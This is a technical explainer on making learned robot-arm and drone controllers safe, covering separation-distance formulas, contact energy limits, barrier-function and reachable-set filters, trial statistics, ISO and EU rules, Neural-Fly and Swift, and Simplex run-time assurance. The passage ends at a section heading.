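Stopping usually makes a robot arm fixed to a workbench safe, while a driverless taxi that stops may block other traffic or come to rest on top of someone. When someone cuts the arm's power, brakes in the joints hold it still. Engineers rely on this when an arm beside a worker runs a learned policy, a network that turns camera pictures and joint angles into movements. Rather than trust the policy, they use a separate safety function, normally made of conventional hardware and software, to limit the arm's speed, its force or how close it gets to people, whatever the policy commands.

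*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports that experts at a 2024 seminar thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, but saw a role for formal methods in the monitors and safety wrappers around a network. Research on robot motion can therefore use control theory and formal proof even when the policy is far too large to verify, because the proofs apply to the wrapper.

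### How far away the arm must stop

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition did not deal with robots that share a workspace with people, so ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed part of that specification. One method the new edition allows is speed and separation monitoring, in which the arm must stop before a person can reach it.

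The smallest distance that allows this is the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* writes it in terms of speeds and times:

*S* = *v*ₕ · (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ · *t*ᵣ + *v*ᵣ · *t*ₛ/2 + *M*.

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the arm, *v*ᵣ is the arm's speed towards the person, *t*ᵣ is the reaction time and *t*ₛ is the stopping time. The third term uses half the arm's speed because that is its average speed while braking to a stop at a constant rate. The margin *M* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm, and how far a hand can reach past a sensor before the sensor detects it.

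Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the standard assumption if nobody measures the speed, and the arm moves at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres. Then

*S* = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement, so stopping the arm sooner reduces how far both the arm and the person travel. At 0.5 metres per second, with equally hard braking, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the distance falls to about 0.69 metres. Software can also solve the formula for the highest speed allowed at the current distance, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a simpler version with three zones. The arm moves at full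 speed while the person is in the green zone, slows in the yellow and stops in the red.

The accuracy of the calculated distance depends on the stopping data. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, before adding margins for the person's position. The calculation assumes that the arm moves at 5 metres per second and stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. These figures are inconsistent, because an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres. Using 25 centimetres instead of 5 increases the calculated distance to about 0.44 metres.

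### Contact at a harmless energy

Keeping people a metre away makes many shared tasks impractical. Power and force limiting, the other main method, allows contact if it is gentle enough. One way to set the limit is to cap kinetic energy, ½*mv*², where *m* is the mass the person effectively feels.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists energy limits for contact between a robot arm and a person, taken from the draft of the new ISO 10218 and from injury experiments. If the arm traps a hand against a table, the limit is 0.49 joules for a blunt part but only 0.02 joules for an edge. The limit for an edge rises to 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move away.

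The tested arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms at the point of contact. At that mass, it stays within the energy limit for trapping a hand at up to 0.48 metres per second with a blunt part, but only up to 0.1 with an edge. The draft standard also treated any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, this arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for trapping a hand with an edge. A robot running a learned policy can pick up a knife or a screwdriver as easily as a sponge, so the safety function needs to detect what the gripper is holding or apply the limit for the most dangerous object it could hold.

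### Control barrier functions

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes each command as little as needed to keep the robot in a safe set. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter enforces the condition

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* · *h*,

where *α* is a positive number. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. When *h* reaches zero, it may not fall any further, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The Lyapunov function for the F-15's controller limited how far errors could grow, while a barrier function only keeps the robot on the right side of a boundary.

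Take a gripper that moves straight towards a glass. Let *h* be the remaining distance *d*, and let *u* be the approach speed. Since *d* changes at the rate −*u*, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *α* · *d*.

With *α* = 2 per second, the filter executes the policy's commanded approach speed or 2*d*, whichever is smaller, where *d* is the remaining distance. The gripper may therefore approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 50 centimetres away, but at only 10 centimetres per second when it is 5 centimetres away. Even if the policy always commands full speed, the distance shrinks no faster than e^(−2*t*), so it never reaches zero. For a whole arm, engineers write one such condition for each part that could hit something, and a solver finds the command closest to the policy's that satisfies them all.

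This example makes two assumptions. The first is that the arm can brake as hard as the condition requires. To follow the limit exactly, the arm must slow down at *α*² · *d*, which is 4 m/s² at a distance of 1 metre. The arm in the separation example can brake at only 3.3 m/s², so it would violate the condition unless engineers chose a smaller *α* or included the braking limit in *h*.

The second assumption is that the glass stays still. If the obstacle is a person approaching at speed *w*, the condition becomes *u* ≤ *α* · *d* − *w*. If the person approaches at walking speed, the arm must stop when they are 80 centimetres away and retreat at 1.4 metres per second when they are 10 centimetres away. If the arm can't move back that fast, or has a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition.

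### Shields based on reachable sets

Another kind of filter avoids the need to retreat by making sure in advance that the arm can always stop in time. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one for an arm that learns by trial and error. The policy chooses a new target for the joints five times a second, and the shield checks the movement 250 times a second:

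1. Plan the next short piece of the movement, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
2. Calculate all the space that the arm could occupy before it stops, and all the space that each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
3. If the two spaces don't overlap, execute the next piece. If they do, carry out the stop that passed the previous check.

Every approved piece of motion comes with an approved stop, so an arm that starts at rest always has a safe way to finish. The proof holds whatever the policy has learned, but it assumes that no part of a person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second, and people can easily swing a hand faster than that.

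Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works there. With random targets, the arm hit the moving person in about 20% of episodes without the shield and never with it. Both versions reached the target in about 65% of episodes. In another 10%, the person walked into the stationary arm, which the method counts as safe. The shield also helped the arm learn in a second test, where the person blocked the shortest path. The arm learned to go round the person with the shield, but without it kept colliding, which ended the episode. The person's movements all came from one recording, shifted slightly in place and time, so the test shows little about how the policy would handle other behaviour.

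The later shield by Thumm and colleagues also allows harmless contact. It checks whether the arm could trap a body part against a table or between two of its own links, then applies the energy limit for either trapped or free contact accordingly. To measure how much the safety rules slow the arm's work, they recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, within reach of a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of a simple back-and-forth movement the arm would have completed under each rule.

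| Safety rule | Share of movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Slow to a harmless energy before possible contact | 92.6% |

In a smaller trial with a real arm, the last two rules achieved 56% and 94%. Better analysis therefore recovers most of the lost work, but it also adds assumptions. The shield needs a map of everything that could trap someone, and its protection depends on people not moving into a painful contact themselves, so a worker who brings a hand down hard on a slow-moving blade could still get hurt.

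### What happens to the policy when a filter interferes

The arm in that comparison followed a fixed path. With a learned policy, a filter can cause problems because its corrections may push the arm into situations that the policy's training never covered. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* using diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a short series of movements like those in human demonstrations. A barrier filter typically pushes the arm sideways, away from the person, into positions that the demonstrations may not cover. Their filter, PACS, uses reachable sets and keeps the arm on the path the policy chose, only slowing it down.

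When a real arm sorted blocks beside a person, it succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with a barrier filter. Across four combinations of task and policy, the average success rate was 80% with PACS and 79% without a filter. Without a filter, every run broke the safety constraint at some point. In each of these runs, the arm moved faster than the rule in force allowed while contact was possible, though it did not necessarily hit anyone.

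The simulated tests show a drop in success that this comparison leaves out. An ordinary controller with no protection succeeded in 91% of runs. PACS's movement planner succeeded in 70% with its protection off, and turning the protection on made no further difference. Römer and colleagues think small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles caused much of the drop. Braking may therefore have little effect on success, but an engineer who replaces the ordinary controller with the whole system could still see the success rate fall by 21 percentage points.

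### Filters for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs the robot's movements. Nobody can list in advance every object and instruction it will encounter, so a filter has to identify what the arm must avoid during the task.

*VLSA* (2025) introduced AEGIS, a filter in which a vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle and locates it in three dimensions. A barrier function then corrects movements that would bring the gripper too close. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, compared AEGIS with their own method, which corrects movements while the model is still generating them. In eight simulated settings from one set of tasks, the vision-language-action model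 alone avoided a collision in an average of 23% of runs, compared with 75% with AEGIS and 84% with the new method.

The new method avoided fewer collisions than AEGIS in four of the eight settings, and its avoidance rate fell to 46% in one of them. It also took about 50% more steps on average. The unprotected model seems to have had a limit of 300 steps, but the new method averaged up to 484, so the two may not have had the same time to finish.

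Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS to prevent collisions involving the robot's wrist and forearm as well as its gripper, and to track moving obstacles. In simulation, this reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%. The test is strict, because moving the obstacle by just over a millimetre counts as a collision. The share of episodes in which the robot touched the obstacle fell from 54% to 13%.

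A filter built on a mathematical guarantee still allowed many collisions because, as Agarwal acknowledges, the real system breaks the guarantee's assumptions. The proof requires a stationary obstacle, exact positions and continuous control, but the filter updates the obstacle's position only every quarter of a second, during which the obstacle moves 12.5 millimetres. If no command satisfies all the conditions, the program executes the policy's original command, so the filter gives no protection when it is most needed. With the filter on, 22% of episodes in one set of tests ended in a collision. The figure was still 18% when the filter knew the obstacle's exact shape and motion, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem.

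Filters can also leave an arm stuck. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that choosing the closest safe command at each moment may hold the arm at the edge of an obstacle instead of moving it around. It proposes keeping the safety condition and adding a preference for commands that follow a route past the obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead changes the training, using more varied demonstrations so that the model can carry on after a correction. These changes make the robot more useful but don't strengthen the safety guarantee.

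### Judging a policy from a few trials

Physical trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back after each run. Römer and colleagues did 30 runs for each combination and saw no violations with PACS. By the 3/*n* bound, this is consistent with a violation rate of up to 10%. The trials are a useful check that the software works, but the case for PACS depends on its proof.

Small samples also make it hard to show that a filter doesn't reduce performance. Römer and colleagues aimed to keep the success rate within 5 percentage points of the unprotected policy's. With 120 runs each with and without the filter, and a success rate near 80%, chance alone can shift the difference by about 10 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 490 runs in each condition, for a single version of the policy. The 37-point gap between PACS and the barrier filter is unlikely to be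 due to chance, even with only 30 runs each.

In Agarwal's tests on a real arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the filter made no difference and the episodes were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The filter therefore probably helped, but the data are consistent with a contact rate anywhere from 4% to 46% when it is used. The arm completed its task in 13 episodes without the filter and 11 with it, a difference too small to interpret.

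Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by pairing them, so that both versions start from the same positions and an easy layout can't favour one of them. Agarwal does this in simulation, using the same random numbers for both versions. The analysis also averages the episodes from each scene before comparing versions, because episodes in the same scene tend to succeed or fail together. One test of 1,600 episodes covers only 32 scenes, so it counts as 32 samples. Testers also need to fix the number of trials in advance or use a statistical test designed for early stopping. If they stop as soon as one version looks better, they will sometimes find differences that don't exist.

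### What the guarantee leaves out

Every guarantee in this section requires the system to know where the person is. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in a laboratory, and a factory could use laser scanners. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* instead uses deep learning to locate people and set the arm's speed. This can let the arm work faster, but it puts a learned component back into the safety function. If the network misses a person in unfamiliar work clothes, as SMIRK did because of its monitor, the shield may allow a movement that hits them.

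Sensors for this job must also meet a level of reliability under ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls. A common level for robots allows fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. To show by testing alone that a network's mistakes are that rare, a thousand robots would have to work day and night for about four months, or three million hours in total, without a mistake.

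Even with perfect sensing, safety limits cover only the hazards that someone has turned into a formula. A slow, gentle arm can satisfy every limit on distance and energy while it pours hot coffee over a worker's hand, because the formulas for separation and contact don't include what the cup contains or where it tips.

Engineers can guard against a hazard such as a spill once they have thought of it, for example by limiting how far a full cup may tilt near a person. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that puts constraints based on the meaning of a scene into a barrier filter. Other researchers train the filter itself to recognise hazards such as spills from camera images. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a filter that prevents a bag from spilling but also stops the robot arm from lifting it. One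 cause is that the filter learned only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so it couldn't tell which of two safe movements was closer to a spill until the last moment. A smoother measure of danger helps, but the filter then relies on a learned model of spilling, which needs its own safety evidence.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power to a humanoid or other legged robot can be dangerous because it may fall. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor would release about 530 joules if it collapsed, more than 300 times the 1.6-joule limit that Thumm and colleagues use for contact with the chest. A falling robot 1.6 metres tall can also hit someone about that far away, so a person may be in danger even when the robot is standing still.

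A shield for such a robot can't end every movement by cutting the power. It could make the robot kneel or sit down, but this takes time and needs working motors, sensors and balance control. If the balance controller is a learned policy, as it now often is, the safety function depends on the component it was meant to guard against. Engineers would need a second, trusted controller that can lower the robot safely from any position. Barriers are simpler, but they keep the robot away from the people it was supposed to work with.

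ISO 10218 doesn't fill this gap. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the part of the 2025 edition for robot manufacturers excludes service robots for the public, products for the home and applications with mobile platforms. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. Until that standard is finished, makers of humanoids have to build their safety argument from general machinery standards, most of which assume that a stopped machine stays where it is.

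### What the new rules ask for

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A manufacturer can't certify such a function alone, even by following a recognised standard. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which leaves room for dispute about whether it covers a network that learned from data but stays fixed in use.

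These rules favour the arrangement described at the start of this section, in which a conventional scanner and a hand-written shield keep people safe. The learned policy then performs no safety function, so the compulsory assessment for learned safety functions shouldn't apply to it. The assessment may well apply if a network locates the person.

The regulation also requires the control system of a machine that learns or acts with some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct it at any time to keep it safe. A shield can enforce the movement space quite easily, but the defined task is much harder to enforce for a VLA that accepts any written instruction. For software that performs a safety function, the machine must record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

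ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, helps engineers decide how much evidence a learned component needs. Engineers first consider how the system uses the component. The most demanding case is a component that makes decisions inside the safety function, such as a network that locates people for the shield. A policy outside the safety function can still affect safety indirectly, for example by steering towards people so often that the shield constantly has to intervene. The least demanding case is a component that engineers have separated so well that it can't affect the safety function.

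The report then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods to show properties such as robustness, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for the third. A large network that recognises people would be hard to place in the first class because it has no complete specification. The document is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the three-part specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements and worked examples.

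## Drones with learned flight control

Most robot arms can be made safe by cutting their power, but a drone would fall, so it needs a controller that keeps working in the air. In some research drones, part or all of that controller is a neural network. In Neural-Lander and Neural-Fly, two systems from the California Institute of Technology, a network predicts aerodynamic forces and a conventional controller uses the predictions to fly the drone. In the racing drone Swift, a network sets the thrust and turning rates. The Caltech systems come with a proof that the drone stays within a certain distance of its path, while the evidence for Swift consists mainly of its race results.

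### A network that predicts the force of the air

Close to the ground, the air beneath a drone's rotors gives it extra lift, which makes a precise landing difficult. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict this force. An expert pilot flew a 1.47-kilogram drone by hand for 350 seconds, mostly at heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres. The researchers calculated the total force on the drone at each moment from its acceleration, then subtracted gravity and the rotors' expected thrust. The remainder was the force of the air, which the network learned to predict from the drone's height, velocity, tilt and rotor commands.

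In flight, the controller calculates the force needed to follow the path and subtracts the network's prediction. This reduced the height error after landing from 13 centimetres to zero and sideways drift by up to 90%. These figures are averages over ten flights. Ten flights without a crash would still be consistent with a crash rate of up to 26%, so the proof matters more than the flights as evidence of safety.

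### From a Lipschitz limit to a tracking bound

The proof needs an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. If the constant is 2, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2.

Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, *W*. The table's spectral norm, *σ*(*W*), is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. Rectifier units never stretch a difference, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, two layers with norms of 3 and 4 can together stretch a difference by a factor of at most 12.

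Spectral normalisation rescales the weights during training to keep this product at a chosen limit *γ*. For a network with *n* layers, the new weights are

*W* · *γ*^(1/*n*) / *σ*(*W*).

With two layers and a limit of 4, each layer gets a norm of 2.

The limit matters because the rotor command depends on the predicted air force, which in turn depends on the rotor command. The controller handles this circularity by using its previous command in the prediction. Suppose the drone needs 14.4 newtons to hover and the network predicts extra lift equal to 10% of the thrust. Starting from 14.4, the command becomes 12.96, then 13.10, then settles at 13.09. A low enough Lipschitz constant prevents each correction from being larger than the last, as would happen if the network predicted extra lift equal to 150% of the thrust.

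The bound on tracking error then follows in four steps:

1. Combine the errors in speed and position into one number, *s* = speed error + *r* · position error, where *r* is a positive constant. The controller pushes back with a force *K* · *s*.
2. Assume that the command changes by at most *ρ* · |*s*| between updates. If the network's Lipschitz constant is *L*, using the old command causes a force error of at most *L* · *ρ* · |*s*|.
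3. Assume that the network's own prediction is never wrong by more than *E*.
4. Take the Lyapunov function *V* = ½*m* · *s*², where *m* is the drone's mass. Then d*V*/d*t* ≤ −(*K* − *L* · *ρ*) · *s*² + *E* · |*s*|, so *V* falls whenever |*s*| is larger than *E*/(*K* − *L* · *ρ*).

The position error therefore shrinks until it is no larger than

*E* / (*r* · (*K* − *L* · *ρ*)).

With *K* = 5, *r* = 2, *E* = 0.4 newtons and *L* · *ρ* = 1, the bound is 5 centimetres. If the network's output can change four times as fast, the bound rises to 20 centimetres, and if *L* · *ρ* reaches 5, there is no bound. Shi and colleagues report that versions of the network trained without spectral normalisation could produce unexpected commands that crashed the drone.

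The assumption in step 2 is too strong. It doesn't allow the command to change when the drone is exactly on its path (*s* = 0), but a drone following a curve has to keep changing its command. The reasoning Shi and colleagues give for the assumption supports only a small constant limit, *c*, on each change. The proof still works with that limit, and the bound becomes (*E* + *L* · *c*)/(*r* · *K*).

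Step 3 is harder to justify because nobody has measured the air force in every possible state. The Lipschitz limit helps here too. Suppose the network is wrong by 0.1 newtons at a height in the training data, its prediction changes by at most 2 newtons per metre, and the real force changes by at most 3 newtons per metre. Ten centimetres away, the error is at most 0.1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3), or 0.6 newtons. But the limit of 3 newtons per metre is an assumption about the air, and the real force can change faster than that at a sharp edge.

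Shi and colleagues tested such an edge by flying the drone partly over a table. The average height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. For this test they trained a new network with the drone's horizontal position as an extra input, so its predictions depended on where the table was during training. If someone moved the table, the network's error could be much larger than the *E* in the proof.

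*Neural-Swarm2* (2020), a later system for groups of drones, also assumes a limit on the network's error and relies on spectral normalisation to support that assumption.

### Adapting to the wind

Neural-Lander's network stays fixed in flight, so it can't adjust to a new wind. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) splits the force prediction into two parts. A fixed network turns the drone's motion into a set of basic force patterns, and 12 coefficients that change in flight set how much of each pattern to add.

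The training data came from two minutes of flight in each of six steady winds, up to 6.1 metres per second. A drone leans into the wind, so a network could learn to recognise each training wind from the drone's tilt instead of learning how the air acts on the drone. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to guess the wind from the force patterns and penalised the first network whenever the guess was good.

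In flight, the coefficients adjust to both the tracking error and the error in the predicted force, with a damping term like the one on the F-15. The tracking error shrinks towards a limit of at most

*C*₁ · *D* + *C*₂ · *N* + *C*₃ · (*μ* · *A* + *B*).

*D* is the largest force that no setting of the coefficients can reproduce, *N* is the largest error in measuring the force, and *μ* is the strength of the damping. *A* is the largest size of the coefficients, and *B* is the fastest rate at which the right coefficients change. The three constants *C* depend on the drone, the network and the controller's settings. Gusts raise *B*, which loosens the limit.

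O'Connell and colleagues compared several controllers on a figure-of-eight path in a wind tunnel. The table shows each controller's average position error in centimetres. The last three columns cover winds beyond those in the training data.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, slow correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
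| INDI, a fast conventional method | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without the learned network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, but its advantage over INDI shrank from 54% with no wind to 14% in the strongest wind. The network trained on a different drone, about half as heavy, did almost as well, which suggests the force patterns are not specific to one machine. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to 4.9 metres per second, the average error was 7.5 centimetres.

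The drone also flew through gates with a minimum clearance of about 10 centimetres, in an average wind of 3.1 metres per second. In the strongest wind, the average error of 8.7 centimetres would have used up most of that clearance. The proof can't be used to determine whether the drone would fit, because calculating the limit requires *D*, and test flights cover only some of the possible winds and manoeuvres. The proof also assumes that the rotors can deliver every command, and O'Connell and colleagues leave flight near the rotors' limits to later work.

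### Swift and the evidence from racing

A racing drone constantly flies near those limits. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous racing drone system. One neural network finds the gates in the camera images. Another, the policy network, takes in 31 numbers, including the drone's estimated position and velocity and the positions of the next gate's corners. It outputs the total thrust and three turning rates, which an ordinary flight controller converts into motor commands.

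The policy learned by trial and error over 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes to compute. It received rewards for getting closer to the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and a penalty for crashing. Kaufmann and colleagues then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, added the differences between simulated and real flight to the simulator, and trained the policy further. In simulations with realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, Swift completed the course, while three alternatives, including a conventional planner, failed to finish a lap.

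Swift raced three human champions on a track with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races (5 of 9, 4 of 7 and 6 of 9 against the individual champions). It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. These results support the claim that Swift could match champions on this track. The number of wins alone is weaker evidence that Swift was the better racer, because it is consistent with a true win rate from 39% to 79%.

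The races are discouraging as evidence of safety. Swift lost ten of 25 races, four after colliding with a gate, four after colliding with the opponent, and two because it flew more slowly. It therefore collided in at least eight races, or 32%, with a 95% range of 15–54%. Swift had no information about its opponent, so solo practice could not have revealed the danger of hitting one. It also depended on the track looking as it did in training, and a change in lighting could make it fail.

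A proof that Swift never hits a gate would have to cover the whole closed loop, including the aerodynamic forces on a drone near its physical limits and the errors of the camera system. That is a bigger obstacle than the size of the policy network, which has 256 hidden neurons, fewer than the 300 in each ACAS Xu network.

According to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, the races took place in June 2022, so they don't show how well the best racing drones fly today. Evidence from racing will still differ from evidence of safety, because winning requires a policy to take risks that a delivery drone should avoid.

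### The Simplex architecture

A drone with a learned policy can have a safety guarantee if the guarantee comes from outside the policy. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) cites papers from 1998 that introduced it as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system was running.

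Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts. The primary controller, here the learned one, normally flies the drone. A backup controller always has a safe command ready, a monitor watches for danger, and decision logic chooses which command reaches the rotors. At each time step, the system works as follows:

1. Predict where the drone will be after the next step if it carries out the learned controller's command.
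2. Check whether the backup could still keep the drone safe from there.
3. If it could, carry out the learned command. Otherwise, switch to the backup.

If the predictions are right, a drone that starts in a state from which the backup works will remain in such states. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with run-time assurance.

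The standards body ASTM covers this approach in its standard F3269. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The second, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft more generally and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. According to AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* (2021), the main condition is that the components of the assurance system must meet whatever design assurance level the safety assessment requires. The strictest requirements can then apply to these components instead of the network, as with the safety cage for cars.

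Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them from the FAA and Boeing, have explained the reasoning behind the second edition. Research on the architecture continues. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, concerns cooperative run-time assurance for autonomous systems.

### An altitude example

The switching condition has to trigger while the drone can still recover, just as the cart approaching a wall had to brake while it still had room to stop.

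The same reasoning applies to a drone that must stay above a minimum altitude, or floor. Suppose it descends at a speed *v*, and the backup levels the drone and raises the thrust until it hovers. The numbers here are assumptions for the example. The backup slows the descent at *a* = 4 m/s², but takes *t* = 0.2 seconds to have any effect. During that delay, a faulty learned controller might cut the rotors, so the drone could speed up at about *b* = 10 m/s². The altimeter can be wrong by *e* = 0.6 metres. The monitor must switch no later than a height above the floor of

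*H* = *v* · *t* + ½*b* · *t*² + (*v* + *b* · *t*)²/(2*a*) + *e*.

Descending at 6 metres per second, the drone may fall 1.4 metres during the delay and reach 8 metres per second. It then needs another 8 metres to stop. Adding the altimeter error brings *H* to 10 metres.

A monitor that used only the current speed would calculate a stopping distance of 6²/(2 × 4), or 4.5 metres, and switch to the backup when the altimeter showed that height. In the worst case, the drone's actual height would then be 3.9 metres. It would fall to 2.5 metres before the backup took effect, and would pass through the floor at about 6.6 metres per second, faster than when the monitor switched.

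### Switching too early

A cautious monitor often takes over unnecessarily. If the learned controller was holding a steady 6 metres per second and the altimeter was exact, the backup would stop the drone 4.3 metres above the floor, so the monitor could have taken over 0.7 seconds later.

Needless switches interrupt the drone's task and, where people are involved, reduce their trust in the system. The F-16 fighter has a run-time assurance system called Auto GCAS, which rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.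 The drone's 0.7 seconds would meet that standard, although a standard based on fighter pilots may not suit a delivery drone.

The margin can be smaller if the monitor takes into account the commands already on their way to the rotors. If those commands will hold the descent at 6 metres per second, the monitor needs to allow only 1.2 metres for the delay, 4.5 for stopping and 0.6 for altimeter error, so it can wait until the drone is 6.3 metres above the floor before intervening.

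Even for a hovering drone, *H* is 1.3 metres, so a monitor that used the ground as the floor would never let the drone land. Auto GCAS avoids the equivalent problem by not activating during landings. If a drone's monitor were also inactive during landings, the drone would lose its protection just where the ground effect makes control difficult, so it would need a separate landing monitor with tighter limits.

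### Switching back and forth

The system also needs a rule for returning control. In an unlatched design, the learned controller takes over again as soon as the switching condition clears. If the descent in the example was steady, the backup has slowed the drone to 4 metres per second by the time it is 6.3 metres above the floor. At that speed *H* is only 6.1 metres, so the learned controller regains control. If the drone dives again, the monitor switches back to the backup almost at once.

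This rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out the motors and disturb other equipment on board. One remedy is hysteresis, which requires a larger margin to return control to the learned controller than to take it away. For instance, the drone might have to be 2 metres above *H* before the learned controller could resume. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as reaching a stable hover or getting an operator's approval. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Barrier functions, which adjust commands gradually, avoid the abrupt switch but usually need more computing power.

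Switching to a backup can also cause errors in a controller that learns in flight. While the backup is flying, the drone leaves its planned path for reasons unrelated to the wind. If Neural-Fly's coefficients kept adapting to that tracking error, they could be wrong when the learned controller resumed. Engineers could freeze the coefficients during a recovery, much as the F-15's limiter stopped its network from learning.

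### When the backup is unsafe

The backup in the example controls only vertical speed. In the worst case, the recovery takes 2.2 seconds, with 0.2 seconds for the delay and 2 seconds to stop the descent. A drone that also flies forward at 5 metres per second covers 11 metres in that time, so it would hit a wall 8 metres ahead. If the backup makes the drone climb, it could hit a bridge or another drone above it.

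Engineers can add a backup for each danger, but the backups may conflict. One may command a climb to avoid the ground while another commands a descent to stay out of restricted airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, which may mean breaking the less important limit. An integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

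Another option is to check each recovery plan in flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup can be a neural network that nobody has proved safe. As with the robot arm's shield, the drone follows the last approved recovery plan if the backup can't produce a new safe one. Mehmood and colleagues used this method to prove that neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

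A recovery plan must also end somewhere safe. A multirotor can stop and hover, while a fixed-wing drone has to circle in clear air. Hovering is safe only while the battery lasts, so a drone low on power needs a plan that ends on the ground. Checking that plan requires knowing what is below the drone.

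## Drone obstacle avoidance and permission to fly

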